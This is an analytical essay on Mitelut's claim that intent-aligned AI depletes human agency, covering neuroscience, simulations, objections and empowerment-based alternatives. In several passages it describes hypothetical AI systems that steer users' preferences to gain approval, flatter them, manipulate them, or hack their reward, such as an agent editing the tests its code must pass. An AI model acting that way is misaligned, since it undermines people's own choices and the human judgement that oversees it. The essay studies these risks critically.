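# Catalin Mitelut's argument that intent-aligned AI erodes human agency

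## Catalin Mitelut and the neuroscience behind his argument

Catalin Mitelut is a neuroscientist who argues that an AI system can do exactly what people intend and still leave them with less control over their lives. This can happen because a capable AI will influence what people intend.

Mitelut criticizes intent alignment, a standard many AI safety researchers use, under which an AI is well behaved if it acts as the person it serves intends or would approve. He wrote the fullest statement of his argument, the 2023 preprint *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, with Ben Smith of the University of Oregon and Peter Vamplew of Federation University Australia. The preprint takes its idea of alignment from other researchers, and Mitelut's forum summary of it gives two statements as typical. Evan Hubinger calls an agent aligned if it takes no action that people would judge bad, dangerous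 or catastrophic. Ajeya Cotra writes that misaligned systems "violate human intent in order to increase reward".

Cotra's standard concerns what a person wanted at the outset, while Hubinger's concerns a judgement of actions, which people might make later and with more information. Hubinger calls his standard "impact" alignment and defines "intent" alignment separately. Mitelut groups the two because both use human judgement as the final test, and he doubts that it can serve as one once an AI has begun to shape it.

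### Career and papers

Mitelut came to AI safety from neuroscience. PL Network's *Catalin Mitelut*, an entry in a directory of technology teams, lists a PhD from the University of British Columbia, work at the Allen Institute for Brain Science, and postdoctoral posts at Columbia and New York University (NYU). He also held a post at the University of Basel. Foresight Institute's profile, *Catalin Mitelut*, adds a law degree. PL Network lists him as founder and chief executive of Netholabs, a British neuroscience company, while Foresight Institute lists him as a postdoc at NYU and Basel. Neither profile is dated, but PL Network's puts the NYU post in the past, so Netholabs is very likely his current job.

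Netholabs records brain activity and behaviour in living animals and trains large AI models on the recordings. According to PL Network's entry on the company, its long-term goal is whole-brain emulation, or reproducing the workings of a brain on a computer. This work is in some tension with Mitelut's first post on AI safety, where he expected neural and biometric data to make it much easier to manipulate people.

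That post, *Agency engineering* (2022), appeared on LessWrong, an online forum with much discussion of AI safety. The preprint followed in May 2023, and a shorter version, *Position: Intent-aligned AI Systems Must Optimize for Agency Preservation*, came out in 2024 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Mitelut kept working on neuroscience throughout this period. His study of voluntary movement in mice came out in November 2022, within months of the forum post, and an online bibliography of his computer-science papers lists a theory of "neural emulators" in 2024.

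### Feeling in control and being in control

In this argument, human agency is people's actual capacity to choose their goals and achieve them, now and in the future. The sense of agency is the feeling of causing one's own actions and their effects. The two usually go together. In his summary of the preprint, Mitelut describes the feeling as a proxy that evolution supplied and that worked well enough for most of human history. He says a superhuman AI could leave the feeling intact while the capacity shrank.

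The preprint reviews psychologists' two main theories of where the feeling comes from. In the comparator theory, the brain sends a command to the muscles and uses a copy of it to predict what the body will feel and see next. It then compares the prediction with the actual sensations. The movement feels like one's own if they match, and as if something else intervened if they don't. The usual example is tickling, which barely works on oneself because the brain has already predicted the touch.

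The other theory, apparent mental causation, comes from the psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley. They hold that people infer that they caused an action much as they infer any other cause. A person feels responsible for an action if they thought about it just beforehand, the thought fits the action, and no other cause is apparent.

Neither mechanism depends on where a goal came from. If someone else quietly steers a person towards a purchase, the person's hand still moves as the brain predicted, and the thought of buying still precedes the act. Both theories therefore predict a full sense of agency. Mitelut's argument requires that people can feel this agency while being steered, and this follows from the theories without any unusual assumption.

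The feeling of control can also arise before there is any outcome to compare. In a 2010 experiment by Dorit Wenke, Stephen Fleming and Patrick Haggard, participants pressed a left or right key in response to an arrow, and a coloured patch then appeared. Just before the arrow, the experimenters flashed another one too briefly for participants to notice. When the hidden arrow pointed the same way as the visible one, participants reported more control over the colour that followed. The hidden arrow had only made the choice of key easier, so ease of choosing seems to increase the sense of control directly. This suggests that people may not notice when a helpful system starts making their choices easier.

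In other experiments, people felt control they did not have. Wegner and Wheatley had each participant share a computer mouse with a second person, who was secretly working for the experimenters. The pair moved a cursor over a picture full of small objects and stopped about every half minute. On some trials the accomplice forced the cursor to stop on a particular object, and the participant heard that object's name over headphones. Participants rated the stop as more intended when they heard the word one or five seconds before it than when they heard it thirty seconds before or one second after.

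Ellen Langer's 1975 lottery experiment studied people's sense of control over an outcome. Office workers bought one-dollar tickets, which some chose themselves and others were handed by the seller. When Langer's team later asked to buy the tickets back, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96, although choosing had no effect on the odds. In 2009, Michel Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the parietal cortex of patients who were awake during brain surgery. Mild stimulation gave the patients an urge to move, and stronger stimulation convinced them that they had moved, although sensors on their muscles detected no activity.

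These results show that the feeling can be wrong, but they give little idea of how often it is wrong outside the laboratory, without an experimenter's hidden interference. They also concern movements and bets that last only moments, whereas Mitelut worries about goals that people form over years. Someone who is easily fooled about who stopped a cursor might still be hard to fool about who chose their career. The preprint needs evidence on this longer timescale, which the psychology of movement cannot provide.

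The preprint also relies on priming, which could close the gap if stray cues shaped behaviour without a person's knowledge, but studies claiming to show this have a poor replication record. In the best-known study, from John Bargh's laboratory in 1996, students walked more slowly after working with words associated with old age. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the study in 2012 with infrared timing and found no such effect. They could produce slower walking only when the experimenters expected it. In 2018, 23 laboratories with 4,493 participants retested the claim that thinking about professors improves people's performance at trivia, and found a difference of 0.14 percentage points.

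Priming with hidden arrows, which speeds up or slows down a key press, does replicate well, but the effect lasts for a fraction of a second. So the solid evidence covers brief effects on simple responses, while the evidence for broad unconscious steering of behaviour has mostly failed to replicate. Priming is therefore a weak reason to think people can be steered, though they may still be steerable by other means, such as persuasion or control over what they see.

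### Reading choices from the brain

The preprint's other line of neuroscience is about predicting choices. If a machine can predict what someone will choose before they know it themselves, it may be able to intervene first.

The classic evidence is the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity, recorded from the scalp over the brain's motor areas, that starts roughly 0.5 to 1.5 seconds before a voluntary movement. In the 1980s Benjamin Libet asked people to flex a wrist whenever they liked and to note the position of a fast clock hand when they felt the urge. The reported urge came only a fraction of a second before the movement, well after the build-up had begun. Many readers concluded that the brain makes the decision before the person is aware of it.

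In 2008, Chun Siong Soon and colleagues used brain scans to report a longer lead, of several seconds. Volunteers pressed a left or right button at will, and the scans carried some information about which one they would press. Compared with the 50% expected from guessing, accuracy was a few percentage points higher several seconds ahead and peaked at about ten points higher at the time of movement.

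Mitelut's own study used mice, which can repeat a task far more often than human volunteers can. In *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice* (2022), Mitelut, Zhang and colleagues trained six thirsty mice to pull a lever for water, with no light or sound to prompt them. For three seconds after each reward, the lever gave no water. A camera filmed calcium signals, a marker of neural activity, across the top of the cortex in sessions of about 22 minutes spread over weeks or months. Each mouse made between 1,454 and 6,999 rewarded pulls.

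The team then trained a classifier to tell one-second windows of activity before a pull from windows around random moments, so chance accuracy was again 50%. For each session, they looked for the earliest point from which accuracy stayed significantly above chance until the pull. That point depended heavily on how they analyzed the data.

| Trials analysed | Average lead before the pull, range over six mice |
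|---|---|
| Single sessions | 2.9 to 6.9 seconds |
| Sessions pooled to at least 200 trials | 4.8 to 7.6 seconds |
| Only pulls after 15 seconds without another pull | 1.6 to 3.1 seconds |
| The same pulls, with fast fluctuations filtered out | 3.0 to 7.0 seconds |

The third row matters most because mice often pulled in a rhythm, so a classifier could use traces of the previous pull. The 15-second rule prevents this, but it also leaves fewer trials, drawn from days far apart, which makes decoding harder for reasons unrelated to the mouse's decision. Filtering restored the longer leads, but a filter this slow blends activity across several seconds, and correcting for its delay required a shift of about 3.3 seconds. The unfiltered figures are safer to rely on, and in them the signal still appears well before the movement.

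It is harder to say what the signal represents. The three-second rule gave the mice a reason to wait, and activity in the motor cortex fell for about five seconds before a pull, as one might expect if the animal were holding back. Mitelut and colleagues consider whether the mice were in effect counting. They doubt it, partly because one mouse never seemed to learn the rule and its pulls could still be decoded, but they say they cannot exclude it. The classifier did no better than chance on isolated paw movements, the study's closest equivalent to Libet's wrist flexing. The study also did not measure awareness, so it cannot show that a decision came before the animal knew of it.

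In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed a more modest explanation of the readiness potential. They suggested that when people have no reason to move at one moment rather than another, random brain activity drifts up and down until it happens to cross a threshold, and then they move. Researchers align their recordings to the moment of movement and average the activity that came before it. Because every recording ends with a climb to the threshold, the average shows a smooth ramp even though no decision had been made when the ramp began. On this account the decision is the crossing of the threshold, which comes shortly before the movement and close to when people say they felt the urge to move.

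Mitelut and colleagues argue that the neural activity in their mice has more structure than noise would produce. They also cite a human experiment in which the readiness potential grew with learning, which suggests planning. The learning result is the better evidence, because predicting a movement from earlier neural activity does not by itself rule out Schurger's model. Drifting noise that is about to cross a threshold also differs from noise at a random moment, although a lead of several seconds is hard to explain this way.

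The brain signals may not precede every kind of choice. In a 2019 study, Uri Maoz and colleagues asked people to choose between charities. When the choice decided which charity would receive $1,000, the readiness potential was absent or much weaker than when both charities would get the same amount. Choosing the goals worth protecting from an AI seems more like choosing which charity gets $1,000 than like moving a wrist.

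Mitelut's case also rests on how decoders might improve. In his summary of the preprint, he points out that the number of neurons scientists can record at once doubled every 7.4 years from the 1950s to the 2010s, then rose sharply to a million in mice. He suggests that recording 1% of the neurons in the human cortex, or far fewer, might bring major breakthroughs in decoding action, perhaps within years. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, so 1% is 160 million, or about 160 times the mouse record. Reaching that number from the mouse record would take 54 years at the old rate of doubling. The recent pace is much faster, but it comes from optical methods that are far harder to use in people.

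### A test for agency

The preprint draws on this material to propose a "Turing-like test" for agency, in which an AI tries to predict a person's choices with more than 30% accuracy. The figure probably comes from Alan Turing's 1950 forecast that machines would one day fool a questioner about 30% of the time after five minutes of conversation.

A 30% accuracy threshold for prediction means little without the number of options. If the options are equally likely, chance accuracy is 50% with two options, so an AI at 30% does worse than guessing. With four options, chance is 25% and 30% is only slightly better. With a hundred, 30% would be impressive. A common correction is (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *a* is the accuracy and *c* is the chance level. It gives the share of the possible improvement over chance that the predictor achieves. For an accuracy of 30%, this is −0.4 with two options,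 0.07 with four and 0.29 with a hundred. Predictions from Soon's brain scans, which peaked at about 60% accuracy with two options, score 0.2.

Habit also makes people predictable without AI. If someone orders coffee nine mornings out of ten, a waiter who always guesses coffee will be right 90% of the time. A usable test would have to compare the AI's predictions with the best simple guess from a person's past behaviour, and include choices that matter to that person.

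### Prediction and interference

Even a well-built test would not explain why being predictable should reduce anyone's agency. Mitelut's 2022 post began with this question and traced it to Thomas Aquinas, who asked in the thirteenth century whether people can be free if God knows everything they will do, and concluded that they can. Mitelut attributes this conclusion mostly to God's lack of interest in interfering. That is a loose reading, since Aquinas's main point was that God sees all of time as present. But it leads to the worry behind the post, that people will soon live among powerful predictors and some of them will want to interfere.

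A commenter on *Agency engineering* objected that being predicted doesn't take away free will. The commenter argued that a perfect predictor could exist only in a deterministic universe, where determinism would be the threat whether or not anyone made a prediction. "You don't become unfree when someone predicts you", the commenter wrote. The commenter separated this old puzzle from the practical problem of what powerful AIs might do to people's agency, and added that an AI has many ways to manipulate people besides prediction.

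The objection is right, and it counts against a sentence in Mitelut's later summary, which says that being able to predict what an agent will do decreases that agent's power. Whether being predictable harms an agent depends on what the predictor does with the knowledge. The claim holds in a contest such as matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. A player whose opponent can predict every move loses every round. But the claim is usually false between people who want the same thing. Two friends who lose each other in a crowd are better off if each can guess where the other will go, and a person loses nothing when their doctor knows their habits.

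Mitelut's replies in the 2022 thread come close to this position. He worries there that well-meaning AIs, as well as hostile ones, will put constant pressure on the many causes of human behaviour. But applying this pressure requires a different kind of prediction from the one that the Turing-like test measures. An AI can forecast that someone will vote for a certain party using only the probability of that vote given what it has observed. To change the vote, it must predict how that probability would change if it showed the person one article rather than another. A system can be excellent at the first task and useless at the second. For example, a person who always votes the same way is perfectly predictable but may be almost impossible to influence.

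## Why an AI that follows intent could reduce human choice

Since prediction alone takes nothing from people, Mitelut's case depends on AI influencing what they want, and on that influence leaving them with fewer goals. The argument has four premises:

- People's intentions have causes in the world around them.
- An AI embedded in a society is one of those causes.
- People are easier to satisfy when their goals are simpler.
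- Intent alignment has no penalty for making their goals simpler.

Few people would dispute the first premise. In *Agency engineering*, Mitelut says that individuals are at best good at working out how to reach their goals, while language, culture and status do much to shape those goals. He cites research on group identity, which suggests that progressives will probably support a conservative policy if they hear that their side voted for it, and that conservatives will probably do the same for a progressive policy. The second premise follows once AI supplies much of people's news, advice and entertainment.

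A made-up example shows how the other two work. Suppose an assistant finds a film its user likes 95% of the time, a recipe 70% of the time and a hike 60% of the time. If the user asks for each equally often, the assistant succeeds 75% of the time. If the user comes to want films 90% of the time and splits the remaining requests evenly, the assistant succeeds 92% of the time, and a survey would show that the user is more satisfied, although the assistant has not got better at any of the three tasks.

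These premises show that an AI could narrow people's goals, but not that it will. Good teachers also change what their pupils want, usually by adding interests. Mitelut therefore needs to explain why an AI would make people's goals simpler, and there are two possible explanations. An AI might predict that users with simpler goals will be happier with it later, and plan to simplify their goals. Or training might reinforce behaviour that happened to narrow users' tastes, without any plan. Both depend on how developers measure success. An AI scored on each answer separately has much less to gain from changing its users than one scored on months of user satisfaction.

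### The causal loop

The preprint presents the problem in two diagrams in which arrows stand for causes. The first shows how Mitelut thinks safety researchers see their task. One path concerns matching an AI's goals to human intent, and another concerns preventing deliberate misuse of AI. No arrow leads into human evaluation, so in this diagram nothing influences people's judgement.

In the second diagram, social, biological and other factors influence human evaluation. AI affects some of these factors, which creates a loop from the AI back to the judgement that is supposed to keep it safe. Mitelut's example in *Agency engineering* is an AI asked to cure cancer or end social inequality. While working on this, it might change which solutions people find acceptable, perhaps until they accept constant monitoring of their bodies. They would then have trouble telling whether they approved because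 the solution was good or because the AI had changed their values.

People's current intent guides the AI, the AI changes society, and society shapes what people intend later. A standard based on intent therefore has to specify whether present or future intent counts. An AI judged by future intent can succeed by changing what people want. Using present intent removes that incentive, but the AI may then hold people to wishes they have outgrown for good reasons.

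*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* gives three reasons to expect this loop to reduce people's agency. First, intent alignment leaves humans to judge whether an AI is safe, even though the AI may be shaping their judgement while they still feel fully in control. Second, AI systems don't separately model their effects on human agency. At best, according to Mitelut's forum summary of the paper, they learn that agency is one of many things people value, with no special priority. Third, predictable people are easier to satisfy.

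Only the last of these gives an AI any reason to reduce agency, while the others explain why nobody would notice or stop it. People can also be predictable without having few goals. Someone who swims on Mondays, paints on Tuesdays and sees friends on Wednesdays is very predictable but has a varied life. An AI that benefits from predictability might therefore encourage routine without reducing the number of things people do.

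An AI could also remove options from the world without changing what people want. The forum summary illustrates this with a mouse on a grid that contains basic food, better food, company, danger and something unknown. A superhuman AI trying to maximize the mouse's rewards removes the danger, but it also removes other squares until the grid holds only what the mouse needs to survive. It is unclear why the AI would go that far, since removing company lowers the mouse's reward if the mouse still enjoys it. The example works only if the mouse has already stopped wanting more, or if the AI's measure of reward leaves something out.

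### How this differs from power-seeking and reward hacking

Accounts of humans losing control to AI often start with an AI that has the wrong goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that errors in training and in specifying the task create a gap between what developers intended and what the model learned to pursue. Strong optimization makes this gap dangerous because the model then seeks power, which is useful for almost any goal, and people lose control.

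Mitelut's argument assumes there is no such gap and that the AI has no desire for power. The forum summary says that power-seeking may help an AI with its tasks, and objects to it only where it harms people. The usual account has the AI gaining the power that people lose, but in Mitelut's argument people can lose agency without the AI gaining any. Similarly, a person who stops cooking loses a skill that nobody else acquires.

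Reward hacking is harder to separate from Mitelut's argument. An AI hacks its reward when it finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted, such as a coding agent that edits the tests its program is supposed to pass. In Mitelut's scenario, the user really approves of the result. But if the AI changed the user to get that approval, this is arguably reward hacking too, like editing the tests. His scenario is most clearly distinct from reward hacking when the AI's influence on the user is a side effect of useful work.

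### The simulations

The preprint tests the argument with simple simulations. A simulated person repeatedly chooses among four actions and learns their values by temporal-difference learning. After each reward, this method adjusts an estimate according to how far the reward differed from what the learner expected. A simulated AI works out which action is best.

In the first simulation, all four actions are worth the same on average, but the AI does not rank them equally.

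| Payoff | Chance of payoff | Average value | How often the AI ranks it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 23% |
| 4 | 25% | 1 | 28% |
| 10 | 10% | 1 | 31% |
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 18% |

An AI with exact payoff information would rate all four actions equally. The differences are what we would expect from a small sample. Suppose the AI tries each action 20 times, compares the average payoffs and breaks ties at random. The rarest payoff has a 0.99²⁰, or 82%, chance of never appearing, in which case that action averages zero. If the payoff appears at least once, the action averages at least 5 and almost certainly ranks first, so it ranks first 18% of the time. The same calculation gives 23%, 28% and 31% for the other actions, which match the preprint's figures.

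With more data, the options would still not rank first equally often. After a very large number of tries, each risky action would have an average above 1 about half the time. The certain payoff would rank first only when all three averages were below 1, which would happen about one time in eight. The simulation shows that an AI can favour one option over equally good ones by chance. This does little harm unless the AI's ranking changes what people choose later.

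In the second simulation, the values of the actions drift randomly, and the simulated person continues to use several actions. In the third, the AI also raises the value of the action it rates best at each step, by 1/200 the size of the random drift. After 10,000 steps, the person effectively has one choice left.

Such a small nudge can matter because it always pushes in the same direction, while random steps partly cancel out. After *n* random steps of typical size *s*, the total drift is usually about *s*√*n*. Nudges of *s*/200 towards the same action add up to *sn*/200. After 100 steps, the drift is about 10*s* and the nudges total 0.5*s*. After 10,000 steps, the drift is about 100*s* and the nudges total 50*s*. After 40,000 steps, both are about 200*s*.

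By this estimate, the nudges are only half the size of the random drift when the simulation ends, so feedback probably matters too. One action gets ahead by chance, the AI starts to favour it, and the nudges help it stay ahead when drift might otherwise have let another action overtake it.

But Mitelut and his co-authors built the nudge into the simulation. The AI never learns that influencing the person is useful, and it cannot choose to stop. The result shows that options can disappear once an AI has this kind of influence, but it doesn't support the forum summary's claim that AI systems are "guaranteed to optimize for decreased human agency". A better test would reward an AI for the person's satisfaction, let it choose whether to nudge, and record what it learned to do.

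The preprint also simulates an AI that keeps working from the person's initial values, an idea other researchers have proposed for content recommenders that polarize their users. The preprint reports that this partly mitigates the loss, while the forum summary describes "similar results" to the original simulation. A partial improvement makes sense, because this AI no longer follows whichever action has pulled ahead, but it still pushes the person, always towards the action that looked best at the start. The simulation doesn't test an AI that uses the initial values as a reason to leave the person alone.

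It is also unclear whether the simulated person is worse off. Total reward is much higher with the AI than without it, partly because each nudge makes an action more valuable. If a city improves its buses until hardly anyone cycles, people may not have lost anything, since they can still cycle, but they have lost agency if the cycle lanes disappear, or if they forget how to ride and would have wanted to keep that skill. The simulation records which action people choose and how much reward they receive, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

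The person might still be worse off by the standard of their earlier preferences, or more vulnerable if the one remaining option fails. But someone has to decide whether the earlier or later preferences should count, and Carroll et al. (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, doubt that the problem of changing preferences has a simple solution.

### A more cautious version

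The abstract of *Position*, the ICML paper, makes a weaker claim than the preprint. It says that truthful AIs aligned only to human intent are "insufficient" and that agency preservation "may be a more robust standard that may need to be separated", while the preprint says that it does need to be separated. The weaker claim is much easier to defend because it requires only that intent alignment can fail to protect agency.

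The paper's introduction still makes the stronger claim that intent-aligned systems converge on strategies that reduce human agency "by design rather than by accident". Mitelut bases this on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. He argues that as problems get harder, taking control away from humans becomes the best solution. Goodhart's law is a reason to distrust approval as a target, but it doesn't predict how the measure will fail. An AI could win approval through flattery, for instance, and leave its users with as many options as before.

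### Objections and replies

A commenter on *Agency engineering*, whom Mitelut addresses as Nathan, distinguished "almost aligned" AI, which seems safe at first but gradually warps society, from truly aligned AI, which would actively protect people from such influence. Nathan agreed that people might mistake one for the other, with dangerous results, but was less sure that this was likely.

Mitelut replied that human intent comes from society, which AI will inevitably change. Nobody understands how intentions form well enough to specify which influences an AI should protect people from. To do that, he said, AI would have to help humanity solve the problem of free will and then redesign its goals, which he called "a very tall-order".

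Protecting people may require less understanding than this reply implies. People can tell a school from a cult without a complete theory of how beliefs form, and an AI could learn to avoid the clearest abuses in the same way. But Nathan's answer also partly supports Mitelut's position, because an AI that protects people from harmful influence, including its own, meets a higher standard than one that only does what they currently intend.

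In 2023 a commenter on the forum summary argued that Mitelut was wrong to separate agency from other human values. In the commenter's view, people want several good options and want to choose among them by their normal reasoning. An AI that learned human values would learn this too, so solving the problem of learning values in general would also protect agency.

Mitelut broadly agreed but replied that agency needs priority and probably has to be kept outside the standard optimization process. Otherwise, he said, the process will erode other values, including truth. He added that human values are flexible and that biology sets no firm limit on how far they can shrink.

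Mitelut's reply is persuasive if the AI keeps updating its picture of people's values from people it has already influenced, since it may find that they care about choice less each year. If the AI instead learns their values once and keeps them, it will also keep their present wish not to have their agency eroded. Mitelut would then have to show that the AI would give up agency for other benefits more readily than people would want.

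Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment on LessWrong, made a more practical objection in a 2024 exchange with Mitelut. Mitelut had said that an aligned AI under enough pressure to solve a problem that is too hard will eventually solve it by changing what the human wants. Herd answered that any workable form of intent alignment must stop an AI from doing this on purpose, and that an AI that understood the concept could avoid it.

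Mitelut replied that intent is one of the most complex notions, involving genetics, development, psychology and culture. He said humanity has a good list of things not to do, such as those in the UN's declaration of human rights, but only a vague idea of what a good long-term future would be. Herd said he had meant the narrower claim that an AI needs to understand manipulation well enough to avoid it, and can leave people to decide what they want.

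Herd sets out this approach in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), where AGI means artificial general intelligence. The AI's only goal is to do what its user means by an instruction, and it checks with the user before doing anything important. Herd compares it to a good employee who, when asked to set up a European division, consults the boss about possible plans because each would open some opportunities and close others. An AI like this would preserve some human choice even without a separate measure of agency.

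But Herd admits that an AI that took its goal to extremes might manipulate its user into situations it preferred. He expects people to prevent this by questioning and correcting the AI while it is still too weak to manipulate them, which requires AI to improve slowly enough. A commenter on his post objected that people tend to reward AIs for telling them what they want to hear, even when they ask for the truth. Checking with the user is less useful if the AI has learned to do this.

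Herd's proposal is a good answer to Mitelut's claim that an AI under heavy pressure will deliberately change what people want, but it is weaker against influence that nobody intends. Without ever being manipulated, a user might approve a thousand sensible, honestly explained suggestions over ten years and end up with much narrower interests.

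## Agency preservation as a separate goal, and the research proposed

Mitelut proposes agency preservation to counter this slow, unintended influence. An AI would assess how each of its actions affects people's agency, separately from whether they approve of the action, and would avoid actions that reduce their agency. Building such an AI requires defining agency precisely enough to measure it.

### From philosophy to a formula

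The preprint draws its definition from Amartya Sen and Philip Pettit. Sen, an economist and philosopher, judges people's freedom by what they are actually able to do. A person who fasts may eat as little as a person who starves, but the one who fasts could have eaten. Pettit, a political philosopher, calls people free when nobody has the power to interfere in their choices at will. On this view, a slave whose kind master never gives an order is still unfree, because the master could start giving orders tomorrow.

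The preprint's formula for agency is much closer to Sen's view than to Pettit's. It adds up the value of the goals open to a person and has no term for anyone else's power over those goals.

In simplified notation, *V*(*g*) is the value of a goal *g* after the AI has acted, and a person's agency is

*A* = *w*₁*V*(*g*₁) + *w*₂*V*(*g*₂) + *w*₃*V*(*g*₃) + …

The weight *w* is 1 for a goal whose value held steady or rose, and ζ for a goal whose value fell. When an action affects several people, the AI adds up their agency. It then chooses the action with the highest total of approval plus agency.

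The results depend heavily on ζ. Suppose a person has three goals worth 5 each, and the AI's possible actions affect only the third. Neither this example nor the fix in the last column comes from the preprint.

| Value of the third goal afterwards | Agency, ζ = 0.5 | Agency, ζ = −10 | Repaired formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (no change) | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 4 | 12 | −30 | 4 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 0 | −29 |
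| 0 | 10 | 10 | −40 |

With ζ at 0.5, more damage gives a lower score, as it should. A designer who wanted a harsher penalty might set ζ to −10, but then destroying the goal would score best of the three harmful actions and damaging it slightly would score worst. An AI that had already done a little damage could raise its score by destroying the goal. This happens because the formula multiplies ζ by what remains of the goal, so the penalty disappears when nothing remains.

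Keeping ζ between 0 and 1 avoids the reversal, but then losing a goal never lowers the score by more than the 5 points it was worth. The AI can make that up by raising another goal from 5 to 10, or by gaining 5 more points of approval. Someone whose film recommendations improved for years while their hiking trails disappeared could have the same score as before, although the formula should prevent this kind of narrowing.

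A better formula would penalize the loss itself. The last column adds up the remaining values and subtracts ten times whatever the person lost. More damage now always lowers the score, and designers can make the penalty as heavy as they like. They still have to decide what counts as a loss. If the AI compares people's goals with those they had just before it acted, it will count losses it didn't cause, such as those from ageing. It could instead compare them with what would have happened without it, but it would have to predict that.

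It also matters who assigns the values. If they come from a person's own ratings, an AI could raise the score by making that person fonder of the few goals they have left. To address this, the preprint proposes that AI systems should increasingly make these evaluations in place of humans, by looking ahead to what people will be able to do. *Position* keeps this emphasis on explicit, forward-looking evaluation in its formal definition.

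The preprint simulates one safeguard against the small, steady nudges described earlier, a hard limit on how far the AI may shift the values of the simulated person's actions. Mitelut and his co-authors call this solution trivial, and some arithmetic shows why. If each nudge is 1/200 of a random step, a limit of ten random steps stops the AI after 2,000 nudges in one direction. By the end of the run, at step 10,000, random drift is typically about ten times the limit, so the AI's nudges no longer determine which action wins. The simulation's designers can read the values directly and know exactly how much of each change came from the AI, but nobody can do that for a real person's interest in hiking.

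### Four research topics

The field that Mitelut and his co-authors propose, agency foundations, is largely an attempt to make such measurements possible. It has four topics.

Benevolent games are a branch of game theory for players of very unequal power, where the stronger player tries to preserve the weaker one's options. For example, if an AI negotiates with the same person every month and can predict most of what they will say, the problem is to find a strategy that reaches deals that suit both sides and leaves the person just as able to refuse next time.

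Another proposed research topic is how AI systems represent agency internally. A language model might use the same internal pattern to represent a prisoner, a child with strict parents and a worker in debt to an employer. If researchers found such a pattern, they could test whether strengthening it changed the model's advice.

The preprint also proposes stating human rights as algorithms, turning each right into a test that software can run. Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for example, protects the freedom to hold opinions without interference. A program testing for this right would need a way to tell whether a news feed had interfered with a reader's opinions or just informed the reader.

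Learning from internal states is the topic closest to Mitelut's own scientific work. An AI would learn what people value from brain activity or other bodily signals as well as from their behaviour and stated approval. One question is whether anyone could tell from a recording if a person already had a wish or an AI had just prompted it. This is probably a long way off, given how hard it was to interpret the signal that preceded a mouse's lever pull.

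Of the four, human rights are the most immediately useful in practice. The UN's 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights has 30 short articles, many of which protect the means by which people choose and pursue goals, including free movement, free choice of work, education and a part in government. An AI could check a plan against this list before acting. The list also stays the same when a user's wishes change, so an AI can't pass the check by persuading the user to want less.

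The Declaration would catch only fairly serious harms, though, so it is more useful for setting a minimum level of agency than for measuring it. It would not catch a loss of interest in painting, for example, because nobody has a right to remain interested. Rights also conflict, and Article 29 allows the law to limit them to protect other people's rights and the general welfare, so an AI would still need judgement.

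### Training AI to give people more choice

Other researchers have built measures that an AI can optimize. In 2022 Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues trained an agent to increase the number of states that another agent could reach, without telling it what the other agent wanted. Such an agent may learn to open a door for the other agent because the other agent can then reach more places.

Counting reachable states leaves out who decides which one occurs. A passenger in a locked taxi may reach any street in the city, but only if the driver chooses to go there. Many researchers therefore use empowerment, which measures how much information a person's actions carry about what happens next. It is high when different actions lead to different results, and zero when the person's actions make no difference to what happens.

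Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) show in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* that empowering one person can harm another. They built small grid worlds with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an AI assistant, and trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment. They compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. The trained assistant left the bystander less empowered in 27% to 96% of the generated worlds, depending on the conditions.

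These worlds are deliberately cramped, and the bystander never learns to work around the assistant, so the percentages are weak evidence about offices or homes. A more useful finding is that the rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective even when the layout stayed the same. A more capable assistant also did not always do more harm. Both results suggest that designers can avoid much of the harm by accounting for bystanders, as in the preprint's formula.

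But the preprint counts them with a plain sum, in which a large gain for one person can outweigh the ruin of another. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, offer a more careful way to combine people's power. They define a goal as any state of the world someone might want. For each goal, their AI estimates the chance that a person with that goal would reach it, discounting for delay and allowing for human mistakes. It squares these chances, adds them up and takes the logarithm to base 2, which gives the person's power in bits. Someone certain to reach whichever of two goals they choose has one bit, and with four such goals they have two. Squaring favours reliable options, so four goals with a 50% chance each come to zero bits.

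This measure handles the three-goal example correctly. If a value of 5 means certain success, 4 an 80% chance and 1 a 20% chance, the measure starts at 1.58 bits and falls to 1.40, 1.03 or 1.00 as the damage gets worse.

Heitzig and Potham combine individuals' power with a formula in which extra power counts for less the more someone already has. A setting controls how strongly the formula protects the people with the least power. One bit of power is a free choice between two options. With the setting at 3, the protection is strong enough that no gain to seven people with one bit each, however large, can justify taking away an eighth person's only bit.

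The AI in this proposal has no information about what people actually want and does not estimate it, which removes the incentive central to Mitelut's argument. It gains nothing if a user comes to want only films, because the user's ability to reach a hiking trail still counts just as much. It would register a loss if the user forgot how to cook, because the user would be less likely to succeed at making dinner.

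However, the measure captures people's capacity to achieve goals but not their capacity to choose them, so it covers only half of what Mitelut means by agency. It is based on how well people would do if they had a given goal, so someone whom an AI has gradually put off hiking may lose no power by this standard. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a later version might weight goals by the AI's evolving estimate of what each person wants. That would probably make the AI more helpful, but it would also bring back the reward for steering people towards goals that are easy to satisfy.

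The evidence for this approach is still theoretical. Heitzig and Potham prove results about small models with a few choices and leave tests of the method to a later paper.

### Cost, usefulness and consent

Measuring agency could require an enormous amount of computing. A world that takes only 20 yes-or-no facts to describe has about a million possible states, and an AI would have to consider how every affected person might move among them for years. Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier version of their proposal, gives an exact method that works backwards from every possible ending, and a learning method that approximates it for larger problems. It also describes a substitute from Yuqing Du and colleagues, who measured how varied the outcomes would be if a person acted at random. This is quick to compute, but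 it would hardly change if the person lost an option that takes years of planned effort to reach, such as a career in medicine. A system that strongly optimized the substitute could neglect such options, and Mitelut sees the same weakness in approval.

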